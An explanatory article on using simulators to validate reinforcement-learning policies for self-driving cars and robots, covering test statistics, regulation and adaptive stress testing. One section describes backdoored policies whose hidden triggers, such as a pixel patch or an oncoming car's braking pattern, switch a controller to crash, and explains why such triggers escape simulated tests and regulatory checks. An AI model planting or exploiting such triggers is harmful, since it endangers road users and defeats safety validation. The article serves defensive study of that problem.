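# Simulators for validating safety-critical reinforcement learning in robotics and driving, and their limits for finding hidden triggers

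## Policies, simulators and hidden triggers

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use these methods to train walking robots, robot arms and self-driving cars. Because partly trained robots and cars can fall or crash, engineers do much of the training and much of the later testing in a simulator, a program that imitates the physical world.

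Simulated tests can find many ordinary mistakes. They are much less effective at finding sabotage, where someone has made an otherwise well-behaved controller misbehave in response to a trigger. This is partly because the trigger rarely appears in tests.

### Policies and returns

When a self-driving car crosses an intersection without traffic lights, its controller might receive camera images, the car's speed and the estimated positions of nearby vehicles ten times a second, and each time output a steering angle and an acceleration. The rule that maps these observations to actions is the car's policy, usually written π. The policy is typically a neural network, so an engineer can't look up a line of code to learn when the car will brake.

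Murphy (2024) distinguishes the state of the world from the observation in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including a cyclist behind a parked van. The observation is what reaches the sensors. Much of the literature drops this distinction to keep the formulas short and writes a policy as π(s), a function from the state s to an action.

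Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far side, −100 for a collision and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a policy does slightly better by arriving sooner. The choice of γ matters because, at ten steps a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, which is short for a driver waiting for a gap in traffic.

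Training increases the expected return, the average over many runs, which can hide a rare disaster. With the rewards above, and ignoring the discount, one crash in every 10,000 crossings lowers the average by about 0.01, which a developer watching the average climb during training would hardly notice.

### What a simulator does

A simulator repeats one operation, which *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) writes as two functions. STEP takes the current state and an action and draws the next state at random from the possible ones, and REWARD scores the move. If the car is thirty metres from the junction and the policy outputs gentle braking, the simulator works out where the car, a van from the left and a pedestrian will be a tenth of a second later, then passes that new state back to the policy. This repeats until the car is across, has crashed or has run out of time. One such run is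 called a rollout. Because the next state is partly random, two rollouts from the same start can end differently.

Developers use the same simulator for training and validation. Training uses the rewards from each rollout to update the policy. During validation the policy stays fixed, and the tester wants to know how it fails and how often.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the second job in terms of a system under test, its environment, and disturbances, meaning anything the tester may vary, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, sensor noise or another car's acceleration. A failure is any violation of a safety property, such as the requirement that the car never hit anyone. They say a developer may deem a system safe if no failure has turned up after adequate exploration of the possible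 disturbances, or if the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. Neither proves that the system is safe. Formal verification seeks such a proof by reasoning about the system's internals, but Corso and colleagues consider large neural networks generally too big for it.

### Replayed drives and closed-loop simulation

Open-loop testing is the cheapest way to test a driving policy. The tester shows the policy each moment of a recording in which a human driver crosses an intersection, and measures how far the policy's planned path departs from the human's. Because the recording is fixed, the policy's plans don't affect what it sees next.

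Suppose the policy steers slightly too far left. In an open-loop test, the error moves the car a few centimetres and does not carry over, because the next recorded frame puts the car back where the human driver was. In closed-loop simulation, the next observation comes from where the policy put the car, and fifty steps later it may be in the wrong lane. *CriticalScenes* (2026) similarly notes that a planned path that looks reasonable beside the recording may behave differently once the car has to replan repeatedly in a scene that responds. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop testing scores a policy in the situations an expert driver gets into, while closed-loop testing scores it in the situations it gets itself into. The survey adds that comparison with a recording can also lower the score for good driving. For example, a policy would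 lose marks for going safely ahead of a van that the human driver waited for.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Only eight driving systems had complete scores on both. The two rankings of these systems agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), although some systems changed places. The part of the NAVSIM score that measures progress along the route predicted closed-loop success fairly well (0.83). The part that measures collisions predicted it much less well (0.45), which is more worrying for safety work.

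*DriveE2E* (2025), another driving benchmark, generates new observations for the tested car but makes every other road user follow its recorded path. This keeps the traffic realistic and the test repeatable, but the other road users can't react to the tested car. If the tested car drives more slowly than the human driver did in the recording, a van coming from the left can hit it.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) let the surrounding vehicles react to the tested car. The car and the traffic around it update ten times a second, and each new set of positions becomes the next observation. They tested the same planner with several kinds of traffic. The rate of collisions involving the tested car was 1.53% with replayed traffic, 2.33% with vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (a standard formula that adjusts a vehicle's speed to the one in front), and 1.45% with their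 own learned vehicles. A simulator's failure rate therefore depends on the simulated traffic as well as the policy. The Intelligent Driver Model does badly at junctions because it has no rule for a car coming from the side. In the learned version, only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car react, and the rest replay their recordings.

The labels don't reliably distinguish these arrangements. The correlation study treats NAVSIM as open-loop, the survey calls it a non-reactive simulation, and Peng and colleagues list it as closed-loop without reactive traffic. Below, closed-loop simulation means simulation in which the car's actions shape what it observes next and other road users respond to the car.

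### Natural failures and triggers

A natural failure is unintentional. It might occur because the policy encountered few cyclists in training, or because the designers forgot to penalise blocking an ambulance. A trigger is an input or sequence of events that someone planted to make the policy switch to harmful behaviour. At the intersection, it might be a small coloured patch in the corner of the camera image or a particular pattern of braking by an oncoming car. A policy with a trigger is called a backdoored policy or, in some papers, a Trojan policy.

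An attacker needs access to the policy, during or after training, to plant a trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) links this risk to the growing use of pretrained policies from outside vendors and public repositories, where users save the cost of training but don't know how the policy was trained.

Their definition of a backdoored policy has two parts. They divide all states into two sets that do not overlap, normal states and triggered states, and write:

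π(s) = π_win(s), if s is a normal state

π(s) = π_fail(s), if s is a triggered state

The names come from competitive games, where π_win plays to win and π_fail loses quickly. For the car, π_win crosses the intersection safely and π_fail might accelerate into the cross traffic. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the same form. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) uses a looser one, in which the backdoored policy behaves approximately like a clean policy without the trigger and approximately as the attacker intended with it. This is probably more accurate for a real network, which has to learn both behaviours and may reproduce neither exactly. Under either definition, a tester who tries only normal states finds little or nothing wrong, because the average return and the collision count look like those of a clean policy.

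Some triggers take effect in a single step, and others unfold over many. *BehaviorGuard* illustrates the first kind with a patch of three by three pixels and the second with a sequence of actions over four consecutive steps. Chen and colleagues consider sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, and treat the patch as a sequence of length one. The two-part function still applies to these sequences, provided the state records how much of the sequence has happened. For example, if the trigger is an oncoming car that brakes, releases and brakes again, the state stays normal through the first two moves and becomes triggered after the third, even though the camera image at that instant may look like any other.

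Long triggers can be extremely rare in ordinary testing. If the oncoming car has five possible moves at each step and only one exact ten-step sequence is the trigger, a simulator that moves the car at random will produce that sequence about once in 9.8 million (5¹⁰) attempts. Traffic does not move at random and a real trigger may tolerate some variation, so this figure gives only a sense of scale.

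### The defender's position

The defender is whoever must decide whether the policy is safe to deploy. Chen and colleagues give the defender black-box access, meaning the defender can feed the policy inputs and watch its actions but cannot see its weights or training data. A buyer is in that position if the vendor offers only a query interface, and in practice also if the network is too large to inspect.

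The defender also has a simulator for trying out candidate inputs. Chen and colleagues consider this a modest assumption. Developers in safety-critical fields already stress-test policies in simulation, and operators of robots, industrial plant and communication networks increasingly keep digital twins, which are simulated copies of a particular machine or site. The researchers acknowledge that the environment in which the defender observes the policy may also have been tampered with.

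The defender does not know whether a trigger exists or what it is, and cannot control when the adversary will use it after deployment.

Black-box access also makes it hard to tell a natural failure from a triggered one, because the two are defined by their origin and the defender sees only that the car crashed. Chen and colleagues therefore define a valid trigger by its effect, as any sequence of adversary actions that leads to a low return.

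### What a clean record establishes

Suppose the defender runs N independent rollouts of the intersection and none of them fails. Let p be the true probability of failure in one rollout. The chance that all N come out clean is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean record, set the chance of such a record at 5% and solve:

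(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three. If N runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A thousand crossings without a failure bound the rate at about 0.3%, and a million bound it at about three in a million.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which offers guidance on pooling clinical studies, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that zero observed events do not show a treatment is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. The same question applies to the tester's software. If it registers only collisions, it will record a crossing as clean even when the van had to swerve off the road.

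The word "independent" matters too. A tester who replays a thousand recorded crossings a thousand times each has not made a million independent runs.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, ran into the practical limit with a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay standing. They trained five agents, each for somewhat under 300,000 episodes, and the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. With p = 1/110,000 and N = 300,000, the chance of seeing at least one fall is about 93%. A tester who ran slightly more episodes than the developer used for training would therefore still see no falls about one time in fifteen. At 10,000 runs, which is closer to what a tester might do in practice, the chance of seeing a fall drops to about 9%. Uesato and colleagues write of "a false sense of safety", and these were natural failures that nobody had tried to hide.

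### Who sets the frequency

Now let the intersection policy carry a trigger that comes up by chance in one rollout out of a hundred million, so that p = 10⁻⁸, and let the defender run a million rollouts. The chance of meeting the trigger even once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Ninety-nine such test campaigns out of a hundred would end without a single triggered run. A hundred million rollouts would raise the chance to 63%, and it takes three hundred million to reach 95%, a number that would be forbidding as miles on real roads.

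The rule of three gives a correct bound here. After a million runs without a failure, it puts the failure rate below three in a million, and if the policy fails only when triggered, the true rate in the simulator is at most one in a hundred million. For a natural failure, such a low rate would be reassuring. Suppose low sun on a wet bus shelter blinds the car once in a hundred million crossings, and about as often on the road as in the simulator. The operator can then expect about one crash in a hundred million crossings and decide whether to accept that risk.

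A trigger has no such fixed rate. Let q be the share of crossings in which the trigger appears. Then

overall failure rate = q × (failure rate when triggered) + (1 − q) × (failure rate otherwise)

In the simulator q is 10⁻⁸, so the first term is close to zero, and a million rollouts contain on average 0.01 triggered crossings. A million rollouts without a failure therefore bound the failure rate on normal states but give almost no information about the failure rate on triggered states. After deployment, an adversary who knows the braking pattern can perform it whenever the car approaches the junction. For that car q is then 1, and it crashes as often as the planted behaviour works, which may be nearly every time. The adversary cannot wait at every junction, so q may stay small across a whole fleet, but every car running the same policy has the same trigger, and the adversary can choose which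 car to attack and when.

In the framework of Corso and colleagues, an adversary may choose disturbances freely, but each disturbance also has a probability that models how likely it is in the real environment. Testers need those probabilities to estimate the rate of natural failures. They can ignore them when looking for a trigger, because an adversary picks the disturbance deliberately. They then have to find out whether any disturbance within the adversary's reach makes the policy fail, and they can use search methods that do not wait for rare events to occur by chance. All of these methods still need a simulator that can produce the trigger. If no simulated car can brake in the required pattern, p is exactly zero, and 1 − (1 − p)^N stays at zero however large N becomes.

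## The case for simulation as evidence before deployment

Developers and regulators who rely on simulation mostly worry about natural failures. Their argument starts from the fact that road tests can establish little about rare harms before a car goes into service.

### The miles a road test would need

Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

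Their simplest case is a test without a single death. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a fatal crash, and C is the confidence the tester wants, the number of miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

which is the exact form of the rule of three. With C at 95% and R at 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour cover about 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

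A driving record with no deaths gives only an upper bound on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a car's true death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. If the car is only 5% better, the test takes 215 billion miles.

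Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock give these figures:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
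| Rate better than the human rate, when it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In 2016, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the first 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. That is about 62% of the table's lowest figure for deaths but slightly more than its 161 million miles for injuries, so real driving can now answer some questions that it couldn't in 2016.

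But Waymo collected those miles after it had taken the human driver out of the car, so they could not have informed the decision to do so. The results also don't automatically apply to new software. Kalra and Paddock point out that as the cars improve, verifying each change in their performance takes many millions of miles.

### Testing the dangerous part directly

A simulator lets the tester skip the uneventful miles. Suppose a car meets a wrong-way driver once in 10 million miles, and its policy mishandles one such encounter in a hundred. Then

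crash rate per mile = (encounters per mile) × (share of encounters that end in a crash)

= 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹

or one crash from this cause in a billion miles. In 275 million miles of road testing, the fleet would meet about 27 wrong-way drivers, and there would be about a 24% chance of seeing even one crash. In a simulator, the tester can stage 10,000 encounters with different speeds, distances and road widths. About a hundred of them would end in a crash, which by Kalra and Paddock's formula is enough to estimate the second factor to within 20%.

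The first factor still has to come from road records of how often cars meet wrong-way drivers. The second is only as accurate as the simulated encounter. The method also covers only situations that someone has thought to simulate. Even so, it has no obvious substitute, because nobody can responsibly stage thousands of head-on encounters in real traffic.

The other advantage of simulation is that tests can be repeated. A developer can run the same 10,000 encounters on every new version of the software and see before release whether an update has made something worse. On a real road, the weather, the traffic and the other drivers are never exactly the same twice, so a developer who sees a different result can't be sure that the software caused it.

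### Waymo's generated worlds

In February 2026 Waymo described the Waymo World Model, the newest part of its simulation system. A world model is a neural network that generates what would happen next in a scene, given what the car does. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, and trained it further for driving.

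The additional training matters because Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as cameras. The model generates both camera and lidar data, so the driving system can receive the inputs it would get on the road. Engineers can also give the model an ordinary dashcam video, and it will generate what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

Engineers control the scenes in three ways. They can change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually yielded. They can change the layout, including the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also ask in words for things such as snow, dusk or an elephant in the road. Waymo's examples include a truck facing the wrong way across a street, a flooded cul-de-sac and a tornado.

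The first kind of control makes the simulation closed-loop. Waymo contrasts this with methods that reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions. Those reconstructions break down visually when the car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded what lies there. The World Model generates the missing views. This is useful for testing, but the tester then relies on the model's prediction of what would have been there.

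Waymo says its driving system, the Waymo Driver, has travelled nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds. If "billions" means at least two, that is at least ten virtual miles for every real one. The company calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety. Its description of its World Model comes with videos but no measurements of how often the Waymo Driver fails in the scenes the model generates or how closely those scenes match real ones.

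Waymo also does not disclose there how much of its driving system comes from reinforcement learning. A developer can train a driving policy with rewards, train it to imitate recordings of human drivers, write parts of it by hand, or combine these methods. A simulator can test any of the resulting systems, since black-box access is enough. But much of the research on triggers concerns policies trained purely by reinforcement learning, and those results may not hold for a commercial car that mixes the methods.

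### Robots in physics engines

Robot developers face a similar problem on a smaller scale. To show that a robot arm drops an object less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a drop. At one attempt per minute, the test takes three weeks of continuous running, if nothing breaks and someone resets the object each time.

Much of this work happens in physics engines, programs that calculate how bodies move and collide. MuJoCo, an open-source engine that Google DeepMind maintains, is one of the most widely used in research. At each step, such an engine solves an equation of motion of roughly this form:

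M a + c = τ + Jᵀf

M describes the masses of the robot's parts and how they are distributed, and a is the acceleration of each joint. The term c combines the effects of gravity and existing motion. On the other side, τ is the turning force from the motors, which the policy controls, and f is the force wherever the robot touches something. The matrix J converts contact forces into their effect on the joints. The engine uses the accelerations to move everything forward by a small interval (two milliseconds by default in MuJoCo), then repeats the calculation. Contact is difficult to simulate because real surfaces bend, stick and slip in ways that an engine can only approximate.

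Nvidia's Isaac Lab, a framework for training and testing robot policies, runs thousands of copies of a simulated robot at once on graphics processors. With 4,000 copies, 30,000 attempts take eight rounds.

Nobody knows the exact friction of every bottle the robot will pick up, so testers vary the physical parameters from run to run. Suppose a gripper presses on a bottle from two sides with a force of 10 newtons each. Friction can hold up at most 2 × μ × 10 newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the surfaces grip. A 0.8 kg bottle weighs about 7.8 newtons, so it slips if μ is below 0.39. A simulator that fixes μ at 0.5 will never show a dropped bottle. If the tester draws μ uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot drops the bottle in about 23% of runs, and the developer learns that the policy should grip harder.

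But the answer depends on the range. If the tester had drawn μ from between 0.4 and 0.6, the bottle would never have slipped. The tester therefore needs real friction measurements to choose a reasonable range.

The same variation is common in training, where it is called domain randomisation. A policy trained on both slippery and rough bottles is less likely to depend on one exact value of μ, and more likely to work at the real value.

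### Video models as robot simulators

To use a physics engine, someone has to describe every object in the scene. This is manageable for a box on a table but laborious for a crumpled shirt or a cluttered kitchen, and the rendered images may still look different from real camera images. Some developers have therefore begun to use video-generating networks as simulators.

The video model receives the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these images to choose its next movements. At the end, a person or another model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. The video model serves as STEP and the judge as REWARD.

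Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They evaluate Gemini Robotics, Google's family of robot policies, using Google's video generator Veo as the simulator. They cite another example, a June 2025 report by the robot maker 1X Technologies on its own world model, subtitled "Evaluating bits, not atoms".

Developers can use a video simulator to rank policies, which is easier than measuring how often each one fails. Suppose a team has three versions of a policy that succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of real attempts. If the simulator makes the task somewhat too hard and gives 45%, 55% and 65%, the team will still choose the best version. But a regulator deciding whether that version is good enough would see a success rate 15 points too low. So a video simulator may be useful for development well before its figures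 can support a safety claim.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have also begun to write simulation into law. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). They cover systems that do all the driving within a stated set of conditions, such as motorways in daylight. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), this includes systems that can hand control back to a human driver in other situations.

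There are two instruments because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 treaty. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the European Union and Japan, approved it by consensus, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a site that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation does not bind carmakers directly. Each country that has signed the treaty is expected to begin adopting some or all of the regulation into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

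The other instrument is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty that lets one member country recognise another's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but in a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still describes this one as a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. Even after adoption, a manufacturer has no automatic right to put a driverless car on the road. Countries still issue the approvals themselves, using the common framework, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains.

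The rules set the target at the performance of a competent human driver or better, but do not reduce this to one number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, explains that the manufacturer instead submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. In a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and reports from cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

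For the intersection car, one claim in the safety case might be that it avoids a collision when another driver ignores the right of way. The argument would be that the car detects crossing traffic early enough to stop, up to a certain speed. The evidence might be 50,000 simulated crossings at different speeds and in different light, a few hundred runs on a test track with a dummy vehicle, and the record of trials on public roads. The rules require all three kinds of testing. The simulator covers many variations, the track shows whether the real brakes behave like the simulated ones, and the road trials can bring up situations the engineers didn't plan.

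### When a virtual test counts

A manufacturer could make a car look safe by simulating perfect brakes, so the draft rules require it to show that its test methods are credible. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, this requirement covers track tests, road tests and the simulation toolchain, meaning all the software used to produce a virtual test.

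In engineering generally, to show that a simulation is credible, a developer checks that the program solves its equations correctly and compares its results with measurements. For example, the developer might brake a real car from 50 kilometres an hour on a wet track and run the same manoeuvre in the simulator. If the real car stops in 41 metres and the simulated one in 38, the developer has to explain whether the three-metre difference affects any claim in the safety case. The developer also has to state the limits of the comparison, since measurements on wet asphalt are not evidence about ice.

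The 2026 rules build on earlier ones. European Union law on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, already provides for criteria to assess results from virtual toolchains, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on judging their credibility. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) summarises a draft guide to the new rules, which sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples and covers simulation credibility among other subjects. The drafters planned to submit a revised version in September 2026.

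An assessor can also run confirmatory tests. Guidance proposed by the European Commission in April 2026 would allow these tests to be virtual as long as they stay within what the toolchain can do, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The assessor would choose scenarios by drawing on the manufacturer's description of the system and the claims in its safety case. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that confirmatory tests should check the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing and that the assessor could ask for additional scenarios.

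This is a sensible way to catch a careless or overoptimistic manufacturer, but it is less suited to finding a trigger. A manufacturer that has unknowingly built a backdoored policy into its car can't mention the trigger in the safety case, so an assessor who works from that document has no reason to test for it.

Neither NHTSA's outline of the draft nor UN News' account of the adopted rules lists a test for planted behaviour. The closest subject is cybersecurity. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes cybersecurity under the new framework as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with two earlier UN regulations on cybersecurity management and software updates. Such controls can make it harder for an attacker to alter the policy in a finished car. But if the policy already contained a trigger when the manufacturer bought it,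 the manufacturer would have to find the trigger through checks on the supplier or its own tests.

### What supporters of simulation claim

Few supporters of simulation treat it as sufficient. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road driving with virtual testing, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies, but warned that even with all of these it may be impossible to establish a car's safety before the public uses it. They wanted regulation to change in response to evidence collected after release.

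The UN rules partly address this. Manufacturers must keep monitoring their cars on the road and report critical and significant occurrences, and every vehicle must store safety-relevant data. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and cautioned against treating them as final proof that the technology works.

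The case for simulation is strong for natural failures. A simulator finds many of them before anyone gets hurt, and reports from the road can expose those it misses. If a policy tends to misjudge cyclists at dusk, some cars in a large fleet will probably brake late or swerve before one of them kills someone, and the developer can recreate those incidents in the simulator and correct the policy. A hidden trigger may be so specific that ordinary traffic never sets it off, in which case the first incident reported from the road will be an attack.

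## The case for searching simulations for rare failures

A tester who simulates only encounters with wrong-way drivers will still find no failure in most runs. If the car crashes in one encounter out of a hundred, it avoids a crash in the other 99, and a better policy crashes even less often. Researchers who study rare failures argue that the tester should therefore stop choosing scenes at random. The tester can instead measure how close the car came to a crash in each run and use that to choose the next one.

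### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Such a search can have three aims. Corso and colleagues define them using x, a whole sequence of disturbances, and p(x), the probability of that sequence in the real environment:

- Falsification looks for any x that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation adds up p(x) over every failing x.

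Suppose the intersection car can fail in only three ways. It can hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van (six times in 10 million crossings), a cyclist who swerves (four times in 10 million) or a motorcycle travelling at twice the speed limit (once in a billion). Falsification requires finding only one of these failures, which a developer could then start fixing. The most likely failure is hitting the pedestrian, and the developer should probably fix that first. The total failure rate, which a regulator would ask for, is 1.001 per million crossings.

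A search also needs a score that changes before anything goes wrong, because recording only whether the car crashed doesn't separate near misses from safer runs. The simplest score is the closest distance between the car and anything else. A more general one measures the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a written safety rule. If the rule is that the car must always stay at least one metre from pedestrians, and the closest approach in a run is 1.4 metres, the score is 0.4. A score below zero means the car broke the rule. The search can try variations on the runs with the lowest scores.

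AdvSim, a method that Wang, Pun and colleagues published in 2021, applies this kind of search to the whole driving system. It starts from a recorded traffic scene, alters the paths of nearby vehicles within what is physically plausible, and changes the lidar data to match. Because the driving system has to detect the vehicles as well as plan around them, the search can find perception failures, such as not detecting a car hidden behind another. A test that gave the planner every vehicle's true position would not reveal these failures.

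### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure by making the tester a second decision-making program. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the example of a car approaching a crosswalk. The driving policy stays fixed while the search program controls everything that would otherwise be random, which here means the pedestrian's movements and the car's sensor errors.

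A run begins with the car 35 metres from the crosswalk. The search program picks a disturbance, perhaps a slightly faster step by the pedestrian and a sensor error that places her 20 centimetres too far back. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the car respond and moves forward by one time step. It then reports how probable the disturbance was and whether the car hit the pedestrian. The program receives a reward and picks the next disturbance, until there is a collision or time runs out. Over many runs, it learns which disturbances earn the highest rewards.

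Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the reward at each step as:

R = 0, if the car has crashed

R = −∞, if time has run out without a crash

R = log P(a | s), at every other step

P(a | s) is the probability of disturbance a in state s. Because probabilities are below one, their logarithms are negative, and an unusual disturbance lowers the total more than an ordinary one. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the probabilities' product, so the program gets the highest total by finding the most probable path to a crash.

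For example, one crash might require ten disturbances that each have a probability of 0.3, so their log probabilities total 10 × ln 0.3 ≈ −12. Another might require a pedestrian who sprints, stops and sprints again, with ten disturbances of probability 0.01 each, for a total of about −46. The program ranks the first crash above the second, and both above a run with no crash.

A penalty of minus infinity is the same for a near miss as for a pedestrian who never leaves the pavement. In the crosswalk example, Koren and colleagues (2020) replace it with a large fixed penalty plus an amount that grows with the final distance between pedestrian and car. With this penalty, the program learns early in training to bring the two close together, and it finds collisions sooner.

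Testers can use different learning methods for the search program. One is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the disturbances it has tried. At each branch it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

Q is the average result so far after that disturbance, N(s) is the number of visits to the branch, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the disturbance there. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. After 1,000 visits, the square root is 0.26 for a disturbance with 100 tries and 1.31 for one with four. The program therefore returns to promising disturbances but still tries the others sometimes.

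The other method trains a neural network by reinforcement learning. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network's inputs are the starting conditions and the previous disturbance it generated. It doesn't need to read the simulator's internal variables, which makes it easier to use with a large commercial simulator.

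They compared tree search with a neural network at the crosswalk. The car started between 26 and 44 metres away at 8 to 14 metres per second, and the pedestrian's position and speed also varied. They divided these starting conditions into 32 regions. Tree search, run from the centre of each region, found a collision in 21. A single network trained over the whole range found a collision in every region.

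The comparison somewhat favours the network, because the researchers let it try many starts within each region. When it started from the same centre points as the tree search, it found collisions in 25 regions. Separate networks, each trained at one centre point, found them in 30. But the single network found more ordinary collisions than either the tree search or the separate networks, and it needed only one training run. Dividing each of the five starting conditions into three parts instead of two would have required 243 separate networks.

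The tested car in these experiments used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that also controls some simulated traffic, so the results are stronger evidence about the search method than about learned driving policies. The method depends on accurate models of everyone in the scene, and it can converge on a fairly likely failure while missing a more likely one.

Even correctly identifying the most likely failure limits only the probability of each individual failure, not the total risk. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, every other failure is at most that likely, but a thousand such failures would together have a probability of one in a million.

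### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

Adaptive stress testing can take thousands of runs, which is too slow if the simulator renders camera images and runs the full driving software. Koren and colleagues (2021) therefore search a faster, less detailed simulator first, then use the failures they find as starting points for the search in the slower one.

A crash found in the low-fidelity simulator rarely transfers unchanged to the high-fidelity one. For example, the pedestrian may arrive a fraction of a second too late to be hit. The search program is therefore trained backwards from the crash. It starts in the high-fidelity simulator near the end of the recorded crash, when the car is already close to the pedestrian, and learns to cause a collision from there. Once it succeeds, the starting point moves a few steps earlier and training continues, until the program can cause the crash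 from the beginning. At each stage it has to learn only a short new piece of the path, and it can depart from the recording where the high-fidelity simulator behaves differently.

Some crashes happen only because the simpler simulator is inaccurate. If the researchers move the starting point back five times in a row without producing a failure, they discard the crash and try another. Because training begins near the end of the recording, they can often reject these crashes after a few short runs.

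They tried this with four kinds of simplification and counted the steps of the costly simulator needed to find a failure:

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Searching the costly simulator directly | Starting from a cheap failure | Also reusing the trained search network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds, not 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
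| No filter on the pedestrian's tracked position | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No lidar-based perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

These savings do not account for the steps run in the low-fidelity simulator, which ranged from 25,600 to 112,000. With the missing filter, for instance, the two simulators together used more steps than the direct search. The method therefore saves compute only if a low-fidelity step takes much less compute than a high-fidelity one. Reusing the search network is also less reliable than the table's results indicate, since in other trials a reused network sometimes found no failure where a new one did.

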